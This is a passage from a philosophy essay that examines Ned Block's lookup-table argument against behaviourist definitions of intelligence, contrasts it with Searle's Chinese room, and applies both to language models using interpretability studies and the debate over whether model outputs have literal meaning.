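A variant stores the conversations as a tree. The programmers write one sensible response to each possible opening remark, then one response to each remark that could follow, and so on. If the user has only two possible remarks at each turn, there are eight possible three-turn conversations of six sentences each, so a list of strings contains 48 sentences. The tree needs only 28 because it stores shared beginnings once, but this doesn't make the machine any more intelligent.

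Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", although it can reply sensibly to anything anyone types. If he is right, this capacity is not enough for intelligence, and the definition is false.

This does not quite establish psychologism, which concerns two systems with exactly the same behavioural capacities. The machine might not match any real person. Block admits this gap and suggests that the programmers could use a theory of Aunt Bertha's psychology or physiology to work out exactly what she would say.

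Block also argues that the method is not limited to typed conversation. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such pictures, and so only finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent because of their eyes, so an intelligent being can have a finite number of possible inputs. For any such being, programmers could in principle store a response to every sequence of inputs and use those responses to run a robot that behaves just as the being would.

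### What makes it unintelligent

One might object that, by this argument, the intelligence of any intelligent machine would really be that of its programmers, because people build every computer. Block replies that he does not assume a machine's intelligence always belongs to the people who built it. If engineers ever make an intelligent machine, he expects that they will give it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence will then be its own. Similarly, our intelligence is our own even if our parents went to great lengths to produce it.

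The string-searching machine is different because someone thought of each reply. If it makes a good pun, its programmers can credit the one who came up with it. In that way it is like a two-way radio with a clever person at the other end. But that person has to hear the questions, whereas the programmers may have died before anyone asked one. So the machine itself has the capacity to reply, unlike the radio.

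Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once. He plays each one's moves against the other, and so appears to be a genius. When we find out how he does it, we stop treating his moves as evidence of his intelligence. This does not change what we mean by "intelligent", since it was already part of our concept that performances can mislead.

Block considers the machine unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". These examples suggest a different reason, that it repeats other people's thoughts, but Block rejects this reading in a note to the paper. He says that an identical machine that came into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent.

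Nothing in the machine plays the part that a belief about Spain's capital plays in a person. Thousands of its stored strings mention the capital, and each is independent of the others. If a programmer typed "Barcelona" instead of "Madrid" in one of them, the mistake would affect only that conversation. When a person comes to believe that Barcelona is the capital, the mistake turns up in what she says about embassies, in her travel plans and in her crosswords. In another note Block says that the machine has no mental states at all, which would mean that it neither believes what it types nor intends to type it.

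Block does not say exactly what kind of processing would be rich enough for intelligence, though he suggests it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He thinks he can refute the definition without knowing. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, but it allows that creatures with minds built differently from ours can be intelligent. If Martians who had long talked and traded with us turned out to process information quite differently, it would be absurd to conclude that they had never been intelligent.

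### A machine too big to build

The obvious complaint is that nobody could build the thing. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. The number of possible strings is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Many of these strings would not be sensible conversations, and the tree version is smaller because it has only one response to each remark. If the user types half of the hundred sentences, the tree has (10^15)^50, or 10^750, different endings. That is a vast saving, and it makes no practical difference.

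Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists generally offered their definitions as analyses of mental concepts, and an analysis of a concept has to hold in every case we can coherently describe. If someone defined a forgery as a painting that experts reject, we could refute the definition by describing a forgery too good for any expert to detect, even if nobody had ever painted one.

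His opponents could say instead that they are proposing a law of psychology. But the laws that prevent the machine from being built are laws of physics, which limit how much information fits into a given space. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into something the size of a human head, even with human psychology unchanged. Block concludes that the definition is not a psychological law either.

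This answer seems too quick. Someone might claim only that, in our universe, anything that can talk sensibly for an hour on any topic is intelligent. A machine that could exist only under different physics is no counterexample to that claim. Block gives a better answer in a note. If intelligence and sensible conversation always go together because only a certain kind of cognitive structure can produce such conversation, then we should identify intelligence with the structure and not with the conversation.

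On this view, conversation might still be excellent evidence of intelligence. The string-searching machine gives us little reason to doubt the intelligence of anything we are likely to meet, because nothing we meet could contain such a list. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) suggest that people who treat passing Turing's test as sufficient for having a mind confuse evidence of a mind with the mind itself. Searle made much the same objection to the other-minds reply.

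Block looked for ways to make the machine small enough to exist in the real universe. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has a vocabulary of 850 words. They could also aim for a machine that did only as well as most people, who in a long Turing Test would misread sentences, get bored, ramble, and complain about having to take the test. He suggested a hybrid that stored a relatively small number of trees and used tricks like ELIZA's for everything else. The tricks would only postpone the point at which the store became impossibly large, but perhaps for long enough.

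The hybrid is easier to build than the original machine, but less clearly unintelligent. Suppose users ask it to add numbers. A list of answers for every pair of six-digit numbers would have more than 800 billion entries. A programmer could save almost all of that space with a table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. This method also works for sums that nobody thought of in advance, and a machine that uses it is arguably adding. If the bag contains many methods like this, the hybrid has begun to apply general principles, which is what Block thought intelligence might require. If it contains only tricks as shallow as ELIZA's, we can be as confident as before that the machine is unintelligent, but much less confident that it could keep up a conversation for an hour.

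Block later found a case in which the list would be short. In a 2001 reply to Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, whose theory ties visual experience to how what we see changes as we move, he imagined someone who is nearly blind and can move little more than their eyelids. So few connections between movement and sight would remain that a programmer could write them all down and put them into an ordinary laptop. The theory would then imply that the laptop has visual experiences. This example avoids the problem of size only because the person can do very little, whereas a list covering open-ended conversation would be very long.

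### Dennett's amendment

Another response to the problem of size is to amend the definition. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought the task of intelligence was to avoid such an explosion. Block credits the amendment to Daniel Dennett, who pressed it on him at a conference in 1978 and said he accepted the amended definition.

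The amendment excludes the string-searching machine, but only by making a system's intelligence depend partly on how it produces its replies. Block is surely right that this is psychologism. Anyone who accepts the amendment agrees with his main conclusion and disagrees with him only about how much of a system's internal processing matters.

He also thinks the amendment is ambiguous. If it requires a system to avoid exponential growth altogether, humans might not count as intelligent, because our brains may only put off the explosion for as long as they need to. If it requires only that a system put off the explosion for long enough, the hybrid might qualify.

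The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first. Dennett could accept that the hybrid is intelligent if it can hold a sensible conversation about anything while using no more memory than a brain has. Such a hybrid would store so few replies, and depend so much on its methods, that calling it no more intelligent than a toaster would need a new argument.

### Is the fault in what the machine says?

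In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism, and cites Wittgenstein for the view that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

For this to work, there must be something wrong with how the machine talks. One possible fault is that its words have no connection with its surroundings. If someone asks whether it is raining, the machine types an answer that a programmer wrote long ago, whereas a person would look out of the window. Block considered a similar complaint, that the machine could not discuss current events, and replied that the programmers could simulate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. That reply does not cover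 the question about rain, because even Crusoe can say whether it is raining on his island.

The robot is a better reply. Its programmers have stored a response to every possible sequence of camera pictures as well as to every sequence of remarks, so it says that it is raining when it sees rain, and takes an umbrella. By hypothesis, it behaves just like a person. Ben-Yami's diagnosis is plausible for a machine that only types, but extending it to the robot would require a fault in the robot's behaviour, and there is none. A behaviourist must therefore say that the robot is intelligent, even though it only looks up its responses in a list.

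The machine falls silent when its strings run out, but this doesn't distinguish it from people, who can't converse indefinitely either. Block observes that few of us could pass a Turing Test that lasted ninety years.

### Computing what you would say

Block describes three other devices to cast doubt on an idea the string-searching machine might suggest, that an unintelligent machine can produce sensible conversation only by using very simple processes and an enormous memory. One computes the movements of all the elementary particles in your body to work out what your fingers would type. Another does the same with a theory of your neurons. Neither needs a store of conversations. Both solve the same equations repeatedly, possibly without any exponential explosion, so Dennett's amendment may not exclude them.

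The last device, which uses a theory of your psychology, is the most interesting because it comes closest to thinking. It is a robot that looks like you, with a computer in place of a brain. The computer holds a description of your psychological mechanisms and their current states. When somebody asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, a mechanism produces a description of how the question sounds. The computer uses this and the description of you to deduce that you would think for a while and say "Heraclitus". It then sends a description of that output to another mechanism, which makes the robot say the word.

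If someone asks the robot for the capital of Spain, it will say "Madrid", because the computer has calculated that you would. If you wrongly believed the capital was Barcelona, it would say "Barcelona". The robot needs an accurate account of your beliefs about Spain, but it does not obviously need any beliefs of its own about Spain. A biographer can likewise know what a dead politician would have said about a war without sharing the politician's views.

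Block reinforces the point by replacing the computer with a very small person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes your psychology. This person works out which noise you would make but understands neither the question nor the answer, so the robot seems to simulate your thoughts without thinking them.

Block claims only that the three devices are "arguably" unintelligent and says that his case is incomplete. He was right to be cautious. William Lycan had objected to his earlier example of a robot run by an army of people. Lycan argued, much as Leibniz did about the mill, that someone the size of a molecule, standing inside a brain, would see nothing that looked like experience. Block accepted that such intuitions are too easy to manipulate to be relied on alone. He tried to base his verdict on the string-searching machine on more than intuition by tracing it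 to the extreme simplicity of what the machine does. The psychology simulator is not simple, so its lack of intelligence would need another explanation.

He offers one in a note. In the robot with the little person inside, the causal relations among internal states do not mirror those among our mental states. When you believe it is raining and want to stay dry, the belief and the desire together cause you to take an umbrella. In the simulator, a sentence about your belief and a sentence about your desire combine with a general statement about how people act, and the computer deduces that you will take an umbrella. The general statement helps cause that deduction, but nothing in you corresponds to it, since you need no theory of yourself to pick up an umbrella.

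But engineers could remove that difference by rebuilding the computer so that the state representing your belief acts directly on the state representing your desire, without consulting a theory. Its states would then affect one another much as yours do. By the test in the note, Block would lose his reason for calling the robot unintelligent, even if it behaved exactly as before.

Block's more recent remarks fit this result. In an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* published in January 2026, he said that a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. He distinguished this from consciousness, which he thinks may be more like a rainstorm, in that simulating it does not produce it. Searle thought the same about understanding.

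### How Block differs from Searle

Block and Searle agree that a computer could talk like a person and still have no mind, and teachers and textbooks often present them together for this reason. But they disagree about whether the program a computer runs matters to whether it has a mind.

The man in Searle's room could be given either of two rule books. One is a Chinese version of the list of strings, with instructions to find the conversation so far and copy out the next line. The other contains a program that learns, solves problems and draws conclusions from what it has already said. Searle would say that neither program is enough for understanding. Block thinks the difference between them matters most. The first is unintelligent because of the way it works, which gives us no reason to think the second is unintelligent.

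Block's string-searching machine is not an argument that computers cannot think. The machine is itself a computer program, and Block compares it unfavourably with other possible programs. In a note, he says that Searle uses a similar example to argue that thinking cannot consist in manipulating symbols. Block himself holds that some systems in which little people manipulate symbols are intelligent.

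Block had already replied to the Chinese room in 1980, in a short piece called *What Intuitions about Homunculi Do Not Show*. He returned to it in 1995 in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, where he restates the systems reply for the case where the man has memorised the rules. He adds that the man may not even know that he is implementing a system that understands Chinese.

Searle also argued about intentionality, which even a single belief has, whereas Block argued about intelligence. Block thought intelligence might plausibly consist in having beliefs, desires and other mental states that change one another in certain ways. A system might have a few states that are about something without being intelligent in this sense. So even if a machine is not intelligent, we need a further argument to show that nothing in it is about Madrid. That argument is easy to make for the string-searching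 machine, because it has so little inside.

Searle and Block are more naturally paired in discussions of consciousness. Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), lists both among the theorists who think that conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. Most of Block's recent writing on AI is about consciousness, including *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026). Block told Carroll that we do not know whether consciousness depends on a system's computations or on the mechanisms that carry them out, and that he would give each a 50 per cent probability. He also said that the string-searching machine had "conclusively refuted the Turing Test", and that a mere lookup table is not conscious.

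In the same interview, Block said that language models can state the rules of arithmetic and chess, but that their basic way of computing does not use those rules. His evidence was that they make mistakes, such as treating 5.11 as larger than 5.9 or moving chess pieces illegally. Most of his examples involved GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Mistakes are also weak evidence about method, since a child who forgets to carry the one is still trying to follow the rule. But if psychologism is right, claims of this kind bear on whether the models are intelligent, so they are worth investigating. Block did not say that language models are lookup tables. Whether they are at all like his machine depends on how they work inside.

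| | The Chinese room | The string-searching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Running the right program is enough for understanding and other intentional states. | The capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks is enough for intelligence. |
| Conclusion | No program is enough by itself. | The capacity is not enough, because it also matters how a system produces its replies. |
| Left open | Whether something other than the man understands, and whether a particular computer has intentionality for some further reason. | How rich the processing has to be, and which other programs, if any, are intelligent. |

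## Whether either argument applies to a language model

Block's machine needs a stored reply for every conversation it might have, and a language model cannot store that many. Suppose that ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation. There would then be 10^1500 possible conversations of 1,500 tokens, or a little over a thousand words. Block reached the same figure by counting sentences. Ten may be too many, since the preceding words often leave little choice, but even an average of two would give about 10^451 conversations.

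Now take a very large network, with a trillion weights of 16 bits each. Its whole capacity is

10^12 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits

or two terabytes, which would fit on a disk from an ordinary computer shop. Imagine using all of it for a tree of conversations. Recording one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so there is room for roughly 10^12 tokens. A tree that branches ten ways at each token reaches that size after twelve tokens. The store would be full by the time the user had typed nine or ten words.

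A network's weights cannot hold all the text it learns from. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, had 70 billion weights and learned from 2 trillion tokens (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). At 16 bits a weight, that is about half a bit per token of training text, less than the one bit needed to record a coin toss. Such a network can memorise some passages exactly, but most of what it stores has to be useful for many texts.

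### A store and a bag of tricks

A system can work without a complete list of replies and still be stupid. Weizenbaum's ELIZA had only about two hundred lines of code, yet it could reply to anything a user typed. If a user wrote "You don't agree with me", it swapped the pronouns and asked, "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?", a question nobody had stored in advance. Language models also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, as Millière and Buckner point out in their 2026 survey, but this shows only that they do more than copy.

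Critics of language models usually have in mind something closer to Block's hybrid, with its small store of conversations and its set of tricks. In the most sophisticated version of this criticism, a model blends what it has memorised, so it does well on tasks that resemble examples in its training text and becomes unreliable on tasks that do not. In their earlier work, Millière and Buckner suggest assuming that a model is a mere Blockhead, as philosophers often call Block's machine, and giving up that assumption only if the evidence requires it. Psychologists have long treated claims about clever animals in the same way.

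Neural networks certainly store some of their training data. When researchers label training examples at random, leaving no principle to learn, a network can still memorise the labels for millions of them. Language models also reproduce some of their training text word for word. Lawsuits against OpenAI, including one from the New York Times, cite substantial portions of copyrighted text that its models repeated verbatim.

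An actor who has memorised *Hamlet* may also understand it, so a model's good memory does not show that it lacks other abilities. But remembered answers may be mistaken for worked-out ones. One way to check is to change the questions. The second part of Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes two cases. GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems that were not in its training data than expected from its reported scores. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories in which a character has a false belief, but did significantly worse after small changes to the stories, which still tested the same ability.

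A model that can solve advanced mathematical problems may wrongly answer a variation on the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If the question is changed to two kilograms of feathers, a model that relies on the familiar wording will still answer that they weigh the same.

Most of these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and later models have replaced the ones that failed them. When a later model passes, it is hard to tell why. The model may have a better method, or its training data may include the altered question and a discussion of why earlier models got it wrong.

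### Evidence of general methods

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by controlling what a model learns from. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on sentences in which the subject and verb were next to each other. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two, although no training sentence could have served as a pattern to copy. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", for example, a model has to connect the verb with "keys", even though "cabinet" is nearer.

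Other controlled tests have had mixed results. In 2022, Yao and Koller found that standard networks were almost perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures, but failed almost completely when they had to build structures they had not seen, such as deeper nestings of phrases. Later researchers traced some of that failure to accidental features of the test. When they removed these features without changing the meaning of the examples, the networks did significantly better.

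These experiments test behaviour, whereas Block's question is about what goes on inside. To look inside, researchers often train a second, simple program called a probe to read information from a network's activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is there. Millière and Buckner compare this with throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

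The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network only on written lists of moves, but they could still use probes to read from its activations which discs were on which squares. When they altered the activations so that a probe would read a different disc on one square, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Millière and Buckner conclude that the network's success depends on an internal map of the board.

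A lookup table of games contains nothing like this map. However, later studies of the same network found no single, consistent procedure for keeping track of the board. It seems to have learned what Millière and Buckner call a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. This closely resembles Block's bag of tricks. But while ELIZA's tricks turned one sentence directly into another, the Othello network's rules together produce a description of the position, and its choice of moves depends on that description.

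Othello is also much simpler than the subjects people discuss with language models, so researchers have looked for comparable mechanisms in models trained on ordinary text. A model that processes "Anna has the map and Ben has the torch" must keep track of who has what. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that, on tasks like this, language models add a kind of numerical tag to the vectors for each person and the object that person has, so that Anna and the map share one tag and Ben and the torch share another. The tags are abstract, so the method works even if the model's training text never mentioned Anna and her map.

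In 2025, Wu and colleagues trained a network from scratch on short programs in which one variable takes its value from another. If *a* is 5, *b* equals *a* and *c* equals *b*, the network has to answer that *c* is 5. Early in training it relied on shallow rules of thumb tied to particular contents. Later it developed a general mechanism that followed the chain of assignments step by step, whatever the variables were called, which the researchers confirmed by intervening on its activations. The experiment shows what this type of network can learn when trained only on such programs. It does not show how much of this a commercial language model has learned from the web.

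A study by Kim and colleagues, also from 2025, suggests that language models combine general reasoning with learned knowledge. The models had a general mechanism for syllogisms, arguments such as "All dogs are mammals; all mammals are animals; so all dogs are animals." But when a logical conclusion conflicted with what the models had learned about the world, that knowledge could override the mechanism.

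Many current models write out steps before they answer, but these steps are less informative than they look, so reading them may not let us avoid all this work. Researchers have found that the logic of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that models sometimes do better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

### How rich is rich enough?

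All this evidence counts against the view that language models only look things up. It may also count in favour of their intelligence, but that depends on what Block's "richness" of processing requires, and he only hinted at this when he mentioned abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

Methods that work whatever the subject matter may be necessary for a system to be rich enough, but they are not sufficient. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents from those that do not. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on the content, whereas inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" works for any *p* and *q*. Wu's network uses general methods by this standard, but so does a pocket calculator, which adds all numbers in the same way, and hardly anybody thinks that a calculator is intelligent.

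Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum propose a stricter standard, on which the most basic kind of inference requires logical rules that operate on representations structured like sentences. Millière and Buckner think it is an open question whether Wu's network meets this standard. The standard may also be too strict for Block's purpose. Many animals seem to solve problems by comparing a new situation with ones they remember, using representations more like maps than sentences. If these animals are intelligent, richness cannot require sentence-like representations.

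I think the most useful standard is another of Block's suggestions, that intelligence consists in having states such as beliefs and desires that change one another in certain ways. The string-searching machine fails this test badly because its stored conversations are independent of one another. In a richer system, changing one state would affect everything that depended on it. Researchers could alter whatever leads a model to name Madrid, then check whether its answers about embassies, train journeys and six-letter crossword answers also change. The Othello experiment is a small test of this kind, since changing one square changed the network's predictions about which moves were legal.

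Under this standard, richness can come in degrees and vary by topic. A model might have well-connected states about cities but only memorised phrases about plumbing. It would then be like Block's machine in some parts of a conversation but not in others.

Any standard for intelligence must also be one that people can meet. People are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they believe its conclusion, and Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models make the same kind of mistake. So we cannot call a model unintelligent simply because its knowledge interferes with its logic. Block was not sure what he would say if people turned out to work like his string-searching machine. He thought the possibility absurd, and it is absurd to suppose that people work from a complete list of conversations. It is much less absurd to suppose that much of human thought is a bag of heuristics.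 If it is, finding one in a language model is no reason to call the model unintelligent.

On present evidence, Block's argument does not show that language models are unintelligent. They have a large store of memorized material, many rules of thumb and some general methods, and researchers don't yet know how much each contributes to an ordinary conversation.

### Three thousand years for a word

Searle would not have needed the results to apply his argument to a language model, because he had already extended it to neural networks. Paul and Patricia Churchland had suggested that it worked only against older kinds of AI. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) replied that a single worker could compute, one step at a time, anything that a network computes with many simple units operating at once, so the man in the room could do it too. He also imagined a Chinese gym, a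 hall full of men who speak only English. Each does the job of some part of the network, and none of them understands the Chinese answers that come out.

The Chinese room can accommodate a language model, and the man inside would need to know arithmetic but no Chinese. He would receive a number for each token of the question and enormous tables of weights, instead of rules about shapes. He would multiply and add as instructed until he had a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Then he would pick one, look up its number in a list and copy out the characters next to it.

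It would take him a while. A network performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight that it uses on a token. If it uses 50 billion weights, that is 10^11 operations. There are about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so at one operation a second the man would need

10^11 / (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 3,200 years

for a single token. A reply of seven tokens, like "Madrid is the capital of Spain.", would take him some 22,000 years. If he had begun at the height of the last ice age, he would be finishing about now. Nor could he memorise the rules and go outdoors, as Searle proposed in answer to the systems reply. Merely reading a trillion weights once, at one a second, would take more than 30,000 years.

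The scale of a language model's computation doesn't make it any more likely that the man in Searle's room understands Chinese. He could spend his whole life working on a small fraction of one token without learning what any character means. But the scale should weaken our confidence that nothing else in the story understands Chinese. Nothing else seems able to when we picture a man with a rule book and a few baskets of symbols, but that system is far too small to hold a conversation. The New Statesman (2024) reports Daniel Dennett's objection that imitating our linguistic ability would take billions of lines of code, and that we cannot conceive of a computer doing it. If we cannot picture the system, our sense that it obviously understands nothing is weak evidence that it doesn't.

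A program specifies which steps to take, not how quickly to take them. A believer in strong AI therefore cannot consistently say that the man calculates too slowly to produce understanding but a fast computer would succeed. If understanding also requires speed, then running the right program is not enough, as Searle argued. Anyone who thinks the program is enough must accept that the man's 22,000 years of arithmetic would involve understanding somewhere.

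More people could also run the program faster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger Penrose imagined a version of the gym the size of India. If India's 1.4 billion people each did one operation a second, and passing the results around took no time, they would produce a token in just over a minute. Penrose was no more willing to attribute understanding to this version than to the room. Others will find understanding less implausible in a country of people exchanging numbers than in one man with a pencil. But both run the same program, so we cannot tell from these reactions whether running it is enough for understanding.

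The Churchlands suggested that if Searle's gym were big enough, it might have mental features that none of its members had, just as a brain has features that none of its neurons has. Searle agreed that this was possible, but said it would have nothing to do with computation.

### Do the vectors supply the meaning?

Searle objected that programs have syntax but no semantics. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, an article about the Chinese room, argues that this may have been true in 1980 but is false of language models, because their vectors represent the meanings of words. It illustrates this with a map of animals on which one axis shows how deadly an animal is and the other how fast. The rattlesnake, at (8, 3), is closer to the scorpion, at (5, 2), than to the tiger, at (10, 10). A language model has a similar map with thousands of dimensions, on which "shoe" is closer to "boot" than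 to "tree".

The idea that the words around a word reveal its meaning goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris in the 1950s. Later programs applied it by learning a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Those programs gave "bank" a single vector for both rivers and money, whereas a current language model adjusts the vector to fit the rest of the sentence.

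Language models differ from the programs Searle discussed. He said that the symbols in a program can stand for anything the programmer or user wants, and Schank's programmers did decide which symbol stood for a hamburger, but nobody decided what a language model's vector for "tiger" should be. Researchers have to investigate what a given part of the network represents, and an experiment may prove them wrong.

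The obvious reply is that a map of words relates them only to other words. The numbers for the three animals could just as well describe three chairs, with one axis for price and the other for weight. We knew the map was about animals from its axis labels. A network's vectors have no labels, so on this view their geometry is just more syntax.

One answer is that a large enough pattern leaves far fewer possibilities than three points do. There may be only one sensible way to match thousands of words, with all their relations, to things in the world. But the Othello network shows that structure alone does not always determine the match. Reflecting the board along one of its diagonals swaps the squares C4 and D3, leaves the starting position unchanged, and turns every legal game into another legal game. So nothing in the structure of the game makes a given activation about C4 rather than D3.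 If anything makes it about C4, it is that the people who wrote down the moves used "C4" for that square.

Some philosophers think that words, or at least many of them, can have meaning without a link to things in the world. Conceptual role semantics holds that a word's meaning comes from its connections with other words and thoughts, especially in inference. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models learn these connections from text. They pointed out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although there is nothing for it to refer to. Block was a leading defender of conceptual role semantics in the 1980s, but, as Millière and Buckner note, his version included connections with what a creature perceives and does. He was also unsure whether a conceptual role was itself a kind of content or only helped to determine content. A model trained only on text has no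 obvious senses or limbs, and it is unclear whether its statistical connections between words amount to inferences.

Another answer in Nonzero is that many models now process pictures as well as text. Someone can point a phone at an apple, ask what it is, and get the right answer. This is the robot reply again, and the better of Searle's two objections still holds. If the camera makes the difference, meaning comes partly from a connection with apples, so the program was not enough by itself.

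In Searle's sense, everything in a program is syntax, because the machine operates on it according to its form. That includes a language model's learned vectors, so they do not refute his claim about programs. But calling them syntax does not show that they have no meaning. Searle said that the principle that syntax is not enough for semantics was, at one level, "true by definition", and we cannot use such a definition to settle whether a particular state, in a particular machine with a particular history, is also about something.

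The experiments matter much more to Block's argument than to Searle's. Researchers would remove Block's main reason for comparing a language model to a toaster if they found that it answered every question about Spain from one well-connected set of internal states, and would strengthen that reason if they found thousands of separate memorised phrases. Experiments that look for a model's beliefs, or for plans it makes before it writes, bear on his argument in the same way. Searle could accept any of these results without changing his mind, because each describes what program the network has learned to run, and his argument is meant to cover every program. Only discoveries about something besides the program could matter to him, such as the physical powers of the machine or the way its words are connected with the people and places they seem to be about.

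## Whether the words mean anything without a speaker's intention

Most people would say that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true, whether they read it on a museum sign or in a reply from a language model. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree, and use this reply as their example. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the model's sentence has no literal meaning, so it is neither true nor false.

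Literal meaning differs from speaker meaning, which is what somebody means by uttering a sentence. A guest who says "It's cold in here" has uttered a sentence about the temperature, but may mean that the host should shut the window. Speaker meaning requires a speaker with intentions. In 1957 Paul Grice analysed it in terms of what philosophers now call communicative intentions. In this example, the guest intends the host to shut the window, and to do so partly because the host recognises this intention. Grice also hoped to explain literal meaning in terms of speaker meaning. If he was right, words produced without any intention may lack literal meaning too.

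### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models have no attitudes of the right kind.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has one word "bat" for a flying mammal and another for a piece of sports equipment, and what she has said seems to depend on which she had in mind. This holds even when her listeners have good reason to take her the other way. Suppose she mistakes a cricket bat for the animal, and everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They will assume she means the cricket bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most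 people would judge that what she said is false. If her listeners' interpretation determined what she said, her statement would be true.

Pronouns raise the same problem, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will picture Maya in her own glasses. If they know that Sita can see distant things only with her red glasses on, they will picture Sita wearing them instead. With a little more background, Maya could be wearing Sita's. A speaker's intention determines which reading is correct. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model with no intentions wrote the two sentences, there would be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses.

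This ambiguity does not show that the text is meaningless. If nothing is in the window, "A bat is stuck in the window" is false on both readings, so we can sometimes assess a sentence without knowing which sense of "bat" is meant. Other sentences, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", probably have only one reading.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. Marks and noises have meaning only by convention, and conventions differ between communities. In Canada "boot" means footwear, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. When Sita says that there is something in the boot, her intention determines which kind of English she is speaking. She can't mean whatever she likes, since in Toronto she has no reason to expect anyone to think of a car. But without any intention, they argue, nothing would connect her words with one set of conventions rather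 than another.

Emma Borg has suggested that one can accept much of this and still reject the premise, because people may need intentions to set up a convention but not each time they follow it. Somebody had to decide that a red light means "stop", but it still means "stop" when nobody is thinking about it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a speaker's implicit intention depends only on which thought leads to the words. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and if the animal concept led her to speak, she intended to talk about the animal. Their account does not require speakers to think about conventions, which few people could state.

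They give several reasons why language models lack even this. Tokens often don't match the smallest meaningful parts of words. A token has the same identifying number and vector whatever it means, so "bat" has one vector for both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its vectors as standing for words. And because developers train models to predict tokens, any implicit intention a model has would be to predict tokens.

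These reasons are weaker than the first premise. The vector for "bat" is the same in every sentence only at the start, and Stone and Stojnić cite studies in which networks of this kind distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. The numbers in an untrained network could stand for anything, but it does not follow that the same is true of a network trained on English. The last reason looks like the redescription fallacy. Whether any of a model's internal states amount to intentions depends on how the model works. If the first premise is false, the model's outputs could be meaningful even if none of those states are intentions.

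### Ants, waves and useful nonsense

People learn things from language models. A user who asks whether any mammals can fly, for example, may learn from the answer that bats can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with an example adapted from Hilary Putnam. An ant crawls across some sand and accidentally leaves a trail shaped like "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita can hardly help reading it and thinking of either the animal or the kind of bat used in sports. If pressed, she will agree that the trail has no meaning and that she was pretending a competent English speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result of this pretence ersatz meaning.

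The same pretence is useful with a chatbot. We take "bat" to stand for the animal because the answer is then relevant and may teach us something, whereas it would be obviously false of cricket bats. But someone who took "bat" to mean a cricket bat would not have misunderstood the model, because there was nothing to understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore treat the reply much as Searle treated the thirsty lawn.

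The pretence does not explain why the model's text is so much more useful than the ant's. Sita would learn nothing about any window by pretending that the ant wrote English, while users learn a great deal by pretending that a model did, because its text depends on what millions of people have written about bats and other subjects. So even if the model's words have only ersatz meaning, they have a connection with English that the ant's trail lacks.

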